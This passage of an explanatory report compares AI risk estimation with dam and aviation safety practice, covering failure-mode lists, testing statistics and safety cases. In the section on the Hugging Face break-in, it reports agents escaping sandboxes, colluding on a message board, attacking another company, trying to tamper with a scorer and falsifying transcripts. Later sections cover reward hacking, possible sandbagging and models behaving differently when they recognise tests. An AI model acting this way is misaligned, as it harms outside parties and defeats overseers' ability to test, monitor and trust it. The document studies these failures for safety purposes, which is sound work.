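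These difficulties do not affect every AI system. The York researchers' wildfire satellite has a clear boundary, a known purpose and two main kinds of error. For more general systems, a developer could draw a wide boundary, for example by treating all copies of a model and the computers they share as one system. That would improve the safety case, but an accident could still begin outside the boundary.

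### Mathematical guarantees

Some supporters of numerical limits also want firm guarantees against the worst dangers, like the guarantees that Touzet and colleagues found in older industries. Engineers in those industries can give them because they design their systems from known principles. AI developers fit a model's parameters to data, and no one has a complete description of the resulting logic. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into AI systems whose safety people can prove. If developers could meet a limit like Compton's only with a proof, they would have to wait for that research to succeed before building the most dangerous systems.

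The main proposal is called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it as AI that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system could affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are allowed
- a verifier, which produces evidence, such as a mathematical proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

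The guarantee can also be a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. A developer could compare that limit directly with a risk threshold, without relying on the expert guesses in SaferAI's method. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and use cautious assumptions where feasible, but it does not have to describe everything.

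Suppose an AI system controls a dam's spillway gates. The world model describes floods, the reservoir and the gates, and the specification requires the water to stay below the top of the dam. The verifier proves that the chance of violating this requirement is below 1 in 100,000 per year (an invented figure). But if the world model leaves out a communications fault like the one that disabled a gate's limit switch in 1994, the dam can overflow even though the proof is correct. The specification can also be incomplete. If it doesn't limit releases, the AI system could keep the water below the top of the dam by releasing enough to flood the town downstream.

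The main doubt about the proposal is that it cannot yet be applied to frontier AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names two critiques as the most substantive. One is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk in which Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the method has only "moved" the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the world model is accurate enough and the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend their time working out directly what could go wrong.

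In the other critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Dickson thinks that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond these models, and that physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete sets of rules it would need. A reply to Dickson argues that physicists do have a complete account of the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. It adds that engineers do not need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify.

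Designing for verification is a good answer for a gate controller or a piece of software, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because the laws of particle physics do not tell a developer how millions of users will behave. It also does not help with models that already exist. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* also expresses doubt that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal verification, or can do so before advanced AI is in wide use. Better automated proof would reduce the verifier's work, but it would not make the world model accurate.

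Formal results with more modest aims have a similar weakness. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a mathematical limit that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derived on the probability of harm. The limit depends on realizability, the assumption that the true explanation of the world is among those the system considers.

### Whether poor estimates are a reason to stop

Dam agencies also work with poor estimates but still use them to decide which dams to repair first. The Australian dam committee relaxed its limit instead of abandoning old dams that nobody could show to be safe enough. These precedents count against a general rule that people must stop any activity they can't show to be safe.

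However, the old dams already existed and posed a risk whether or not engineers estimated it. Engineers also had records of past failures, and no single failure could kill everyone. A developer deciding whether to train a more capable model is closer to an engineer deciding whether to build a new dam, because the developer can still decline. The dam precedents are therefore more useful for managing models already in use than for deciding whether to build the next one.

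Another reply is that refusing to estimate the risk does not avoid the decision. A company that releases a model without an estimate still accepts some risk, and a government that forbids the model still judges the risk too high. The MIRI essay largely agrees, and calls for companies to state how much residual risk they think they are accepting. When it was written, its author knew of no major developer that had published a concrete estimate.

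The disagreement is therefore more about what to do when nobody trusts the risk estimate than about whether to make one. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds in the meantime. The essay argues against building the system, following the safety-case tradition of presuming a system unsafe.

A halt also has costs and risks. It would delay any medical and economic benefits of AI, and a less careful developer might continue in secret. Some supporters of a halt consider these costs comparatively small. *Live disagreements with people around me*, a November 2026 post carried in LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026), argues that too much regulation would do far less damage than too little. It also argues that society would be unlikely to forget a useful technology and so would probably restart development, and that another decade of research would greatly improve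 understanding of current models. The post gives no figures for these claims.

Whether a halt would save lives overall can depend on the figures, as an invented example shows. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so that a ten-year halt would lead to ten million deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the halt would on average save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800, even without counting future generations. Cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would save an average of 360 million lives. If the original risk were only 1 in 10,000, even removing it completely would save an average of 800,000 lives, far fewer than the ten million lost.

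The effect of stopping also depends on who stops. If ten developers each contributed an equal share of the risk and only one stopped, the total would fall by at most a tenth. The MIRI essay describes efforts to reach an international agreement as among the most cost-effective options available.

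## Can the ways of failing be listed in advance?

An estimate of residual risk adds up the risks from the failure modes that someone has thought of, so any mode missing from the list counts as zero. In the invented example, safeguards had to reduce a risk by a factor of 200. Suppose they stopped every attack on the developer's list but none of the attacks it had missed. The developer would meet the limit only if the missed attacks made up less than 1/200, or 0.5 per cent, of the inherent risk. The list has to be more complete when the required reduction is larger. For the 17,000-fold reduction worked out from the MIRI essay, the missed share would have to be below 0.006 per cent.

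Supporters of numerical limits need a list of the ways of failing so they can add up the risk from each, and a policy based on capability thresholds needs a list of dangerous abilities. In its written argument, Anthropic claims that eight pathways cover the dangers well enough. People who think the method cannot yet be applied to frontier AI doubt that anyone understands the most capable systems well enough to write such a list.

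### Oroville

Dam engineers have decades of practice at listing failure modes, but an incident in February 2017 at Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, took them by surprise. On 7 February, water running down the main spillway, a long concrete chute, got through cracks and joints and lifted part of the slab, and the weak rock underneath quickly washed away. The operators closed the gates to look at the damage, then limited the flow down the broken chute, partly because debris in the river threatened to flood the power station. The lake rose until water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time in the dam's history. The water was only half a metre deep, but it cut back through the hillside towards the concrete weir that held the lake in place. The weir held, but about 188,000 people had to leave their homes.

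The dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, had held failure-mode workshops in 2004, 2009 and 2014. The first two lasted a day each and did not list either spillway failure. The third took two weeks, and one senior engineer called it as thorough as any in that engineer's experience. Its 33 members worked out 20 failure modes in full and ruled out another 31. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), whose investigation the federal regulator required, found that three of those 31 came close to what happened:

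| What the 2014 workshop considered | Why it ruled this out | What happened in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The main spillway loses its concrete lining and the rock beneath erodes | The concrete was in good condition and the rock "very competent" | The slab lifted and weathered rock eroded fast |
| In an extreme flood, water over the emergency spillway erodes the hillside back to the lake | The rock would resist erosion, and the river was about three-quarters of a mile away | A much smaller flow eroded the hillside rapidly towards the weir |
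| Soil and trees from below the emergency spillway block the river | Heavy flows would clear the river, and the dam would not fail | Debris, mostly from the main spillway at first, raised the river and influenced the operators' decisions |

The workshop's members had evidence against these judgements. Geological maps that some of them studied there showed strongly weathered rock where the chute later failed. But the owner's geologist was highly respected and confident that the rock was good, and the others deferred to that opinion. The team had no spillway specialist and apparently did not review the chute's design drawings. It also missed the significance of old warning signs. The concrete had cracked along its drains soon after construction, and unexpectedly large flows had come out of the drains whenever the spillway was in use. Engineers had come to regard both as normal.

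The team narrowed the list further by defining failure as losing control of the reservoir, so it did not count using the emergency spillway as a failure. Nobody described the whole chain of events, in which damage to one spillway leads operators to use the other during a flood far smaller than the extreme one the team had in mind.

The US Army Corps of Engineers later considered how its method would have performed. It thought its engineers would probably have identified both spillway failures but estimated the risk as small, and would have been unlikely to connect the two. Its event trees normally stop at any branch that ends without a breach, so they leave out how a damaged spillway affects the operation of the rest of the dam.

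The Independent Forensic Team had more faith in a procedure that the Bureau of Reclamation introduced in the 1980s, in which examiners go back to the original design and construction records instead of relying on earlier reviews. It believed this would probably have revealed both the weak rock and the failure modes. The type of failure was also already known. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018), a review for the regulator, describes the way the slabs broke away one after another as typical of chute failures that were common in the early days of such spillways. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2019 list of problems to consider includes water pressure lifting chute slabs. Because earlier reviewers foresaw much of the danger and wrongly dismissed it, Oroville is poor evidence that dams fail in unforeseeable ways.

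The regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), changed its rules in December 2021. FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) requires a comprehensive assessment of each covered dam every ten years, including a failure-mode analysis and a partly numerical risk analysis, with a narrower inspection midway between assessments. The owner must also show that the inspection team as a whole has the right expertise for that dam. Previously, the owner only had to submit one consultant's résumé.

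The draft of FERC's *Engineering Guidelines for the Evaluation of Hydropower Projects* (2020) widened the definition of failure to cover any case where part of a project cannot do its job properly and harm results, as with the Oroville spillway. The draft recommends other methods besides the event tree, which follows one chain of events at a time. It also acknowledges that a comprehensive analysis is difficult because a team may not imagine all the ways a project's parts could interact.

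### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, each in its own sandbox, on a benchmark of hacking exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated their behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this effort. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and files.

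Within hours, the agents found a general way to get the answers. They then acted on the mistaken belief that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated. In their written reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

These findings contradict several assumptions that a developer might make in a safety case for such a test:

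| Assumption | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| The sandbox isolates the agents | Agents communicated across sandboxes and attacked an outside company |
| Each agent acts separately | Agents pooled their discoveries, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest |
| An agent would attack only because a user asked it to or because it had some harmful aim of its own | Most often, agents wanted to learn how the test was scored |
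| Transcripts are an accurate record of what an agent did | More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though these were easy to spot |

Assuming that agents act separately can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to escape its sandbox. A developer that tested a few agents would probably see no escapes. If 1,200 agents act separately, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one escapes, and the developer should expect one or two escapes. But if the agents can share the method, all 1,200 might escape.

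The motive was less surprising, because developers already knew that models sometimes cheat on tests or try too hard to finish a task. But an attack on another company to improve a test score does not fit neatly into any of the eight pathways in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI had also seen parts of this failure before July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed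 some warning signs and failed to act on others. As with the cracks and drain flows at Oroville, signs of the failure appeared before anyone treated it as serious.

A developer could have listed "agents escape from the sandbox" years earlier, but an entry that broad gives engineers little help in choosing a safeguard. Dam engineers reject vague entries for the same reason. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader said they had long expected deceptive and ruthless behaviour of this general kind, but had not predicted details such as agents recruiting other agents that had almost used up their budgets.

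Developers can also overlook a failure if they consider the wrong setting. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a safety case written only for public release would not have covered it. CyberScoop quotes the company's finding that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. Tests in that setting could have made the failure mode look negligible.

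The independent evidence covers the agents' actions more fully than the reasons existing safeguards failed. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigators to events from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's own report covers a longer period. They also could not run experiments on the prototype, which OpenAI had shut down.

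### Looking for failures that nobody has seen

Teams that rely on brainstorming tend to list failures they already know about. Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts instead with how people and machines are supposed to keep a system under control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, what commands go out and what information comes back. For each command, they consider whether harm could result from not giving it, giving it in the wrong situation, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or continuing it for too long. Finally, they look for why each of these might happen.

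In a test like OpenAI's, one command is "stop the evaluation". If agents leave their sandbox and nobody gives that command, the situation is dangerous. This could happen because no alert goes off, the alert reaches someone without the authority to act, or the person who receives it thinks the matter is minor. Analysts could find this weakness without predicting a message board or an attack on Hugging Face, and the June alert suggests that the weakness was real. They would have more trouble predicting the message board itself, since a diagram of the intended system would show no link between the agents.

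*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case and found that it could reveal causes that less structured methods might miss. This was an exercise on paper, so it does not show how many real incidents STPA would have caught.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) builds on a family of methods that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident. Assessors start from a classification of an AI system's features, such as what it can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do and which parts of society it could affect. They trace possible paths from each feature to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Working through the classification makes them less likely to overlook a whole area. However, they still have to imagine the paths, and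 a complete classification of features does not guarantee a complete list of the ways those features could combine.

Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI developers still make relatively little use of established hazard-analysis techniques, and that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems.

Incident reports have added to the list of failure modes known to be real. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including how a model's training and use led to its behaviour. It would prefer independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, these investigations.

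Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a failure mode before it does serious harm. But someone has to notice them, and Anthropic overlooked a break-in by its model for about seven months. Reports also can't reveal a failure mode in advance if its first occurrence is a catastrophe.

### How complete a list can be

Physics limits the ways a dam can fail, and engineers have records of failures going back more than a century. Dams age, and their builders' knowledge can be lost, but dams do not gain new abilities. With a general-purpose AI model, each new version, tool or group of users can add failure modes, so the list for last year's model is only a starting point for the next one.

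Some safeguards work even against failures that nobody has listed. Lowering a reservoir, for example, helps against many failure modes. Similarly, OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Broad safeguards like these allow the list to be less complete than the calculation at the start of this section requires. But a developer can't calculate how much less, because it would need to know how well the safeguards work against failures it hasn't imagined.

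Two teams can estimate how many failure modes are missing by writing lists separately and comparing them. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from the overlap between two samples. Suppose one team lists 40 failure modes, the other lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists (all invented figures). The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or 62.5 per cent. If its 50 are also 62.5 per cent of all failure modes, there are 80 in total. The two lists together contain 65, so about 15 are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same failure modes. At Oroville, the same geologist took part in all three workshops and described the rock as sound each time, so the workshops' agreement was weak evidence that it was.

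A better test would compare the lists with what later goes wrong. Before each training run or release, a developer would file a dated list of failure modes and the safeguards against them. Independent reviewers would then judge whether the developer had prepared for each new incident, considered and dismissed it, or missed it. At Oroville, the two spillway failures would count as dismissed and the link between them as missed. Nobody can score the Hugging Face break-in this way, because OpenAI only began to require written safety cases for its training runs afterwards.

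The reviewers would have to require detailed entries, because an entry as vague as "the model does something harmful" would cover every incident and could earn a developer a perfect score. They would also need to give more weight to incidents that caused or nearly caused serious harm, since a list could cover every minor fault and still omit the worst dangers.

Even a good score would not be enough to support a very low risk estimate. If 95 of 100 incidents were on the list, and the other five carried a proportionate share of the risk, the unlisted risk would be ten times what the example requiring a 200-fold reduction allows. To be 95 per cent confident that the unlisted share was below 0.5 per cent, reviewers would need to see about 600 incidents in a row that were all on the list. A poor score would rule out a very low estimate after far fewer incidents. If unlisted failure modes carried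 a third of the risk, safeguards aimed only at the listed ones could never reduce the total by more than a factor of three.

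## Can test results support small probabilities?

A developer with a complete list of failure modes would still have to estimate the probability of each one. The most direct method is to test the system many times and count the failures. This works well for frequent failures, but a rare failure may not appear in any practical number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard faces n trial attacks and stops them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

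(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Each safeguard in the running example has to stop 95 per cent of attempts. After 59 clean trials, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that a safeguard fails less than 5 per cent of the time. If one trial fails, the developer needs 93 trials to support the same claim. Smaller failure rates need far more:

| Failure rate to rule out | Where the figure comes from | Clean trials needed |
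|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | One safeguard in the running example | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | Both safeguards together | About 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | An attacker's chance of success without safeguards | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | The yearly risk limit | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | The US limit per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing | About 3 billion |

A developer could run the tests in the first two rows. Testing the two safeguards together takes ten times as many trials as testing one alone, but the result does not depend on the assumption that they fail independently.

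The developer cannot run the trials that the third and fourth rows require. A trial in the third row is a complete attempt at an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a trial in the fourth is a year of operation. The developer can split the risk into steps and test some of them, but it needs other evidence for the number of attackers and their chance of success. The final figure is small because it is the product of several factors, so a bad estimate of any one of them makes it wrong.

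### Aircraft software and dams

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. By the rule of three, showing that software fails at most once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers. Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the other versions could outvote a faulty one. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the versions fail independently would also take an impractical amount of testing.

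Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. An observer who knows nothing else about a program, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should reason roughly as follows:

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

A record of operation without failure, taken alone, supports only a one-half chance of another failure-free period of the same length. If AI models had run for two years without causing a catastrophe, that record would support only even odds of two more years without one. Anyone who believes the odds are much better must be relying on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

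These results assume that the tests resemble real use, and more testing may not help if they don't. Suppose a developer ran 300,000 clean trials in a setting where failures were 100 times rarer than in real use, a gap like the one OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in. Those trials would rule out only real failure rates above 1 in 1,000. The count of clean trials also restarts with each new version of a model, unless the developer can show that the changes do not affect the failure in question.

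Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the software-related accidents that did happen to mistakes in the requirements, as with the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Engineers achieve this record through slow code reviews, analysis and testing, and by understanding how the software works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can seldom understand learned behaviour this well.

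They suggest adding a "guard", a simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly and that keeps the whole system within safe limits. For example, a short program could block an AI agent from every network address not on an approved list. Engineers could examine the program line by line instead of relying on the number of trials without a failure. A guard works only if engineers can define the danger precisely, so it would be less useful against an AI model that gives bad advice.

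Dam engineers have more data, including enough records of past failures to estimate probabilities near the agencies' limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. For lower probabilities, they add flood statistics, soil physics and expert judgement. Even so, the dam regulator in New South Wales says engineers can have "little confidence" in estimates below 1 in 100,000 per year, and the Bureau of Reclamation calls the uncertainty extreme for events rarer than about one in a million. The yearly limit in the running example is therefore at the point where dam engineers, who have a century of records, begin to doubt their estimates.

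The American dam agencies sometimes also estimate the chance that a dam's true risk is above the limit. An AI developer could do the same. If it reported a central estimate of half the limit and a 30 per cent chance that the true risk was above the limit (invented figures), the 30 per cent figure would be more useful to whoever had to approve the release.

### Asking experts

When risk analysts can't count failures, they ask experts for estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this with SaferAI's six-step method for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state agencies.

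Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to produce as many as 50 estimates of how AI models able to solve increasingly hard hacking tasks would change the attacks. For the other eight scenarios, a language model played five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

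The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder, so it was greatest for the most capable models. Experts should usually give wider ranges when they differ more from the group, but the correlation between stated uncertainty and distance from the group varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate only a third as high as the baseline for a world without AI, and may have overlooked that baseline.

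The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. In two of the other scenarios, the results implied that current AI had reduced the risk, partly because the model's ranges were narrower than those in the baseline figures it had received and so left out some of the worst outcomes.

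Small errors also multiply across the ransomware model's ten factors. If experts overestimated each factor by 50 per cent, the total would be about 58 times too high. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors were independent, many would cancel and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 3.6. Experts can correct individual slips through discussion, but they may not notice a mistake they all share.

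Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The exercise is more useful for showing which estimates need better data, here the number of attackers and the damage they do.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Some kinds of AI misbehaviour are common enough to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts their rates. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the new model was released, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations and compared the rates.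 The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If a risk were predicted to be a tenth of the limit, which is the safety margin dam engineers have generally sought, an error that large would put the real risk at about twice the limit.

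The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and real use, especially in the tools available to the model. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this case, making the tests more realistic would have helped more than running more of them.

Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. But they were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This advantage matters because a developer most needs a forecast when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

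The study shows that developers can forecast rates of a few in 100,000, at least roughly, if they have plenty of realistic data and can check the results. But these are rates per reply, and risk limits usually apply per year. If a service handles a billion conversations a year and the tolerable chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance per conversation would have to be below 1 in 100 trillion. No sample of conversations could show that directly, so the developer would again have to multiply the rate of a more common misbehaviour by estimates of how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe.

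### How much confidence a safety case can earn

A safety case combines many pieces of evidence, and a doubt about any of them can weaken the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated this effect for a small part of a published safety case, which argues that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. All seven components of this part must hold, so a reader would need 99.3 per cent confidence in each to have 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A hypothetical case with 50 such components would require 99.9 per cent confidence in each.

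Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such levels, especially for claims about future events. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. A developer can gain more confidence by supporting the same claim in several ways, such as arguing both that a model lacks an ability and that its safeguards would stop anyone from using it. If two such arguments were independent and each gave 80 per cent confidence, the chance that both were wrong would be 4 per cent.

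Confidence in a claim also differs from the probability the claim states. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose past forecasts of sunshine were right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer might be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. The 5 per cent chance that the claim is false could then account for most of the overall risk. A possible flaw in any argument for a very low risk can have the same effect.

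Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models as a panel of experts to assign a probability to each component. This procedure is easier for others to repeat than one with a human panel, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Their recommendation that outsiders look for flaws in the case is more valuable, because a flaw can be convincing even if nobody agrees on its probability.

### Biology: from test scores to the laboratory

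Tests also mislead if they measure something other than the ability to cause harm. By 2025, leading language models were outscoring experts on several biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models also helped beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, which ran without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence.

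| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the group with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success less likely or more than twice as likely. In Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, saving time is enough to increase the risk, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models were harmless.

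The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a beginner in the laboratory. AISI had found that AI helped non-experts plan a virology experiment, but carrying out a plan also takes manual skill and the right materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The result is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

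A trial of this size also can't measure very small chances of success. Even if nobody in the group with AI had succeeded, the researchers could have used the rule of three to rule out only success rates above about 4 per cent. To show that a novice's chance was below 1 in 10,000, they would have needed about 30,000 novices.

Anterola and colleagues set a numerical threshold for cybercrime but explain that they could not set one for biological weapons, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost nothing to compare their estimates with. For cyberattacks, analysts can use records of past attacks, including whether they succeeded and what they cost. Murray and colleagues, in SaferAI's paper on the six-step method, point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, because by the rule of three, 25 years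 without an attack would rule out only rates above about 12 per cent a year. Most of those years also came before capable AI models.

Available tests also cover the stages of an attack unevenly. Models now do so well on planning questions that some tests can no longer distinguish between them. There are few tests for the later stages, where attackers need physical materials and practical skill. Suppose an attack has a planning stage with a 50 per cent chance of success and later stages with a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. Perfect help with planning would only double the overall chance of success. Help that made the later stages ten times as likely to succeed would raise the overall chance tenfold, but it might not change the scores on today's tests. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are already weakening the barriers at the later stages.

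Anterola and colleagues also describe a series of trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's written laboratory plans. People working with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may instead have recognised the trial and done worse than it could have.

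### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a valve, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

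A model's ability to recognise tests can undermine the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. A developer that ran 300,000 clean trials would have only 30,000 useful ones, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 100,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of such trials would provide evidence about its behaviour in real use.

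Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they did not establish whether models reason about being tested unprompted, or whether they act on that reasoning. Other experiments suggest that some do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, altered a model's reasoning. The model behaved covertly more often when they suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a similar pattern. When researchers suppressed a model's internal features related to test awareness, it mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, though he says questions remain about cause and effect.

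The effect probably varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found only weak links between detecting a test, changing behaviour and responding to attempts to control that behaviour. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. A high score on a benchmark like Li and colleagues' is therefore a reason to investigate a model's test results, but does not show that they are wrong.

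Training can make the problem worse. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in artificial scenarios that closely resembled some of those used in its training. During that training, the share of these tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, models showed signs of test awareness about as often as in real use and much less often than in traditional tests. This approach works best for ordinary conversations. A developer cannot use everyday traffic to build a realistic test of whether a model would help overthrow a government, because that traffic contains no serious requests for such help.

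Test awareness matters most for evidence about a model's own behaviour, including its refusals and any attempt to hide its abilities, and less for evidence about a separate classifier that only screens text. In the running example, the developer could therefore rely more on clean trials of the classifier than on those of the model's honesty.

### Scoring forecasts against what happens

Developers could learn how much to trust their methods by forecasting incidents from test results and scoring the forecasts against what later happens. Before each release, a developer would publish how often it expected users to defeat the safeguards, agents to leave their sandboxes, or criminals to succeed with the model's help. An independent organisation would then count the incidents, as Williams and colleagues did for misbehaviour in ChatGPT.

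If developers made 100 separate forecasts, each giving an incident a 5 per cent chance of happening within a year, about five incidents should follow. If 20 happened, the developers' methods would clearly be understating the risk. Accurate forecasts of this kind would not directly confirm an estimate of 1 in 100,000, but many steps in a risk model have probabilities between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100, and forecasters could check those within a few years. They would also have to check whether the steps tend to fail together, since accurate probabilities for each step do not by themselves justify multiplying them.

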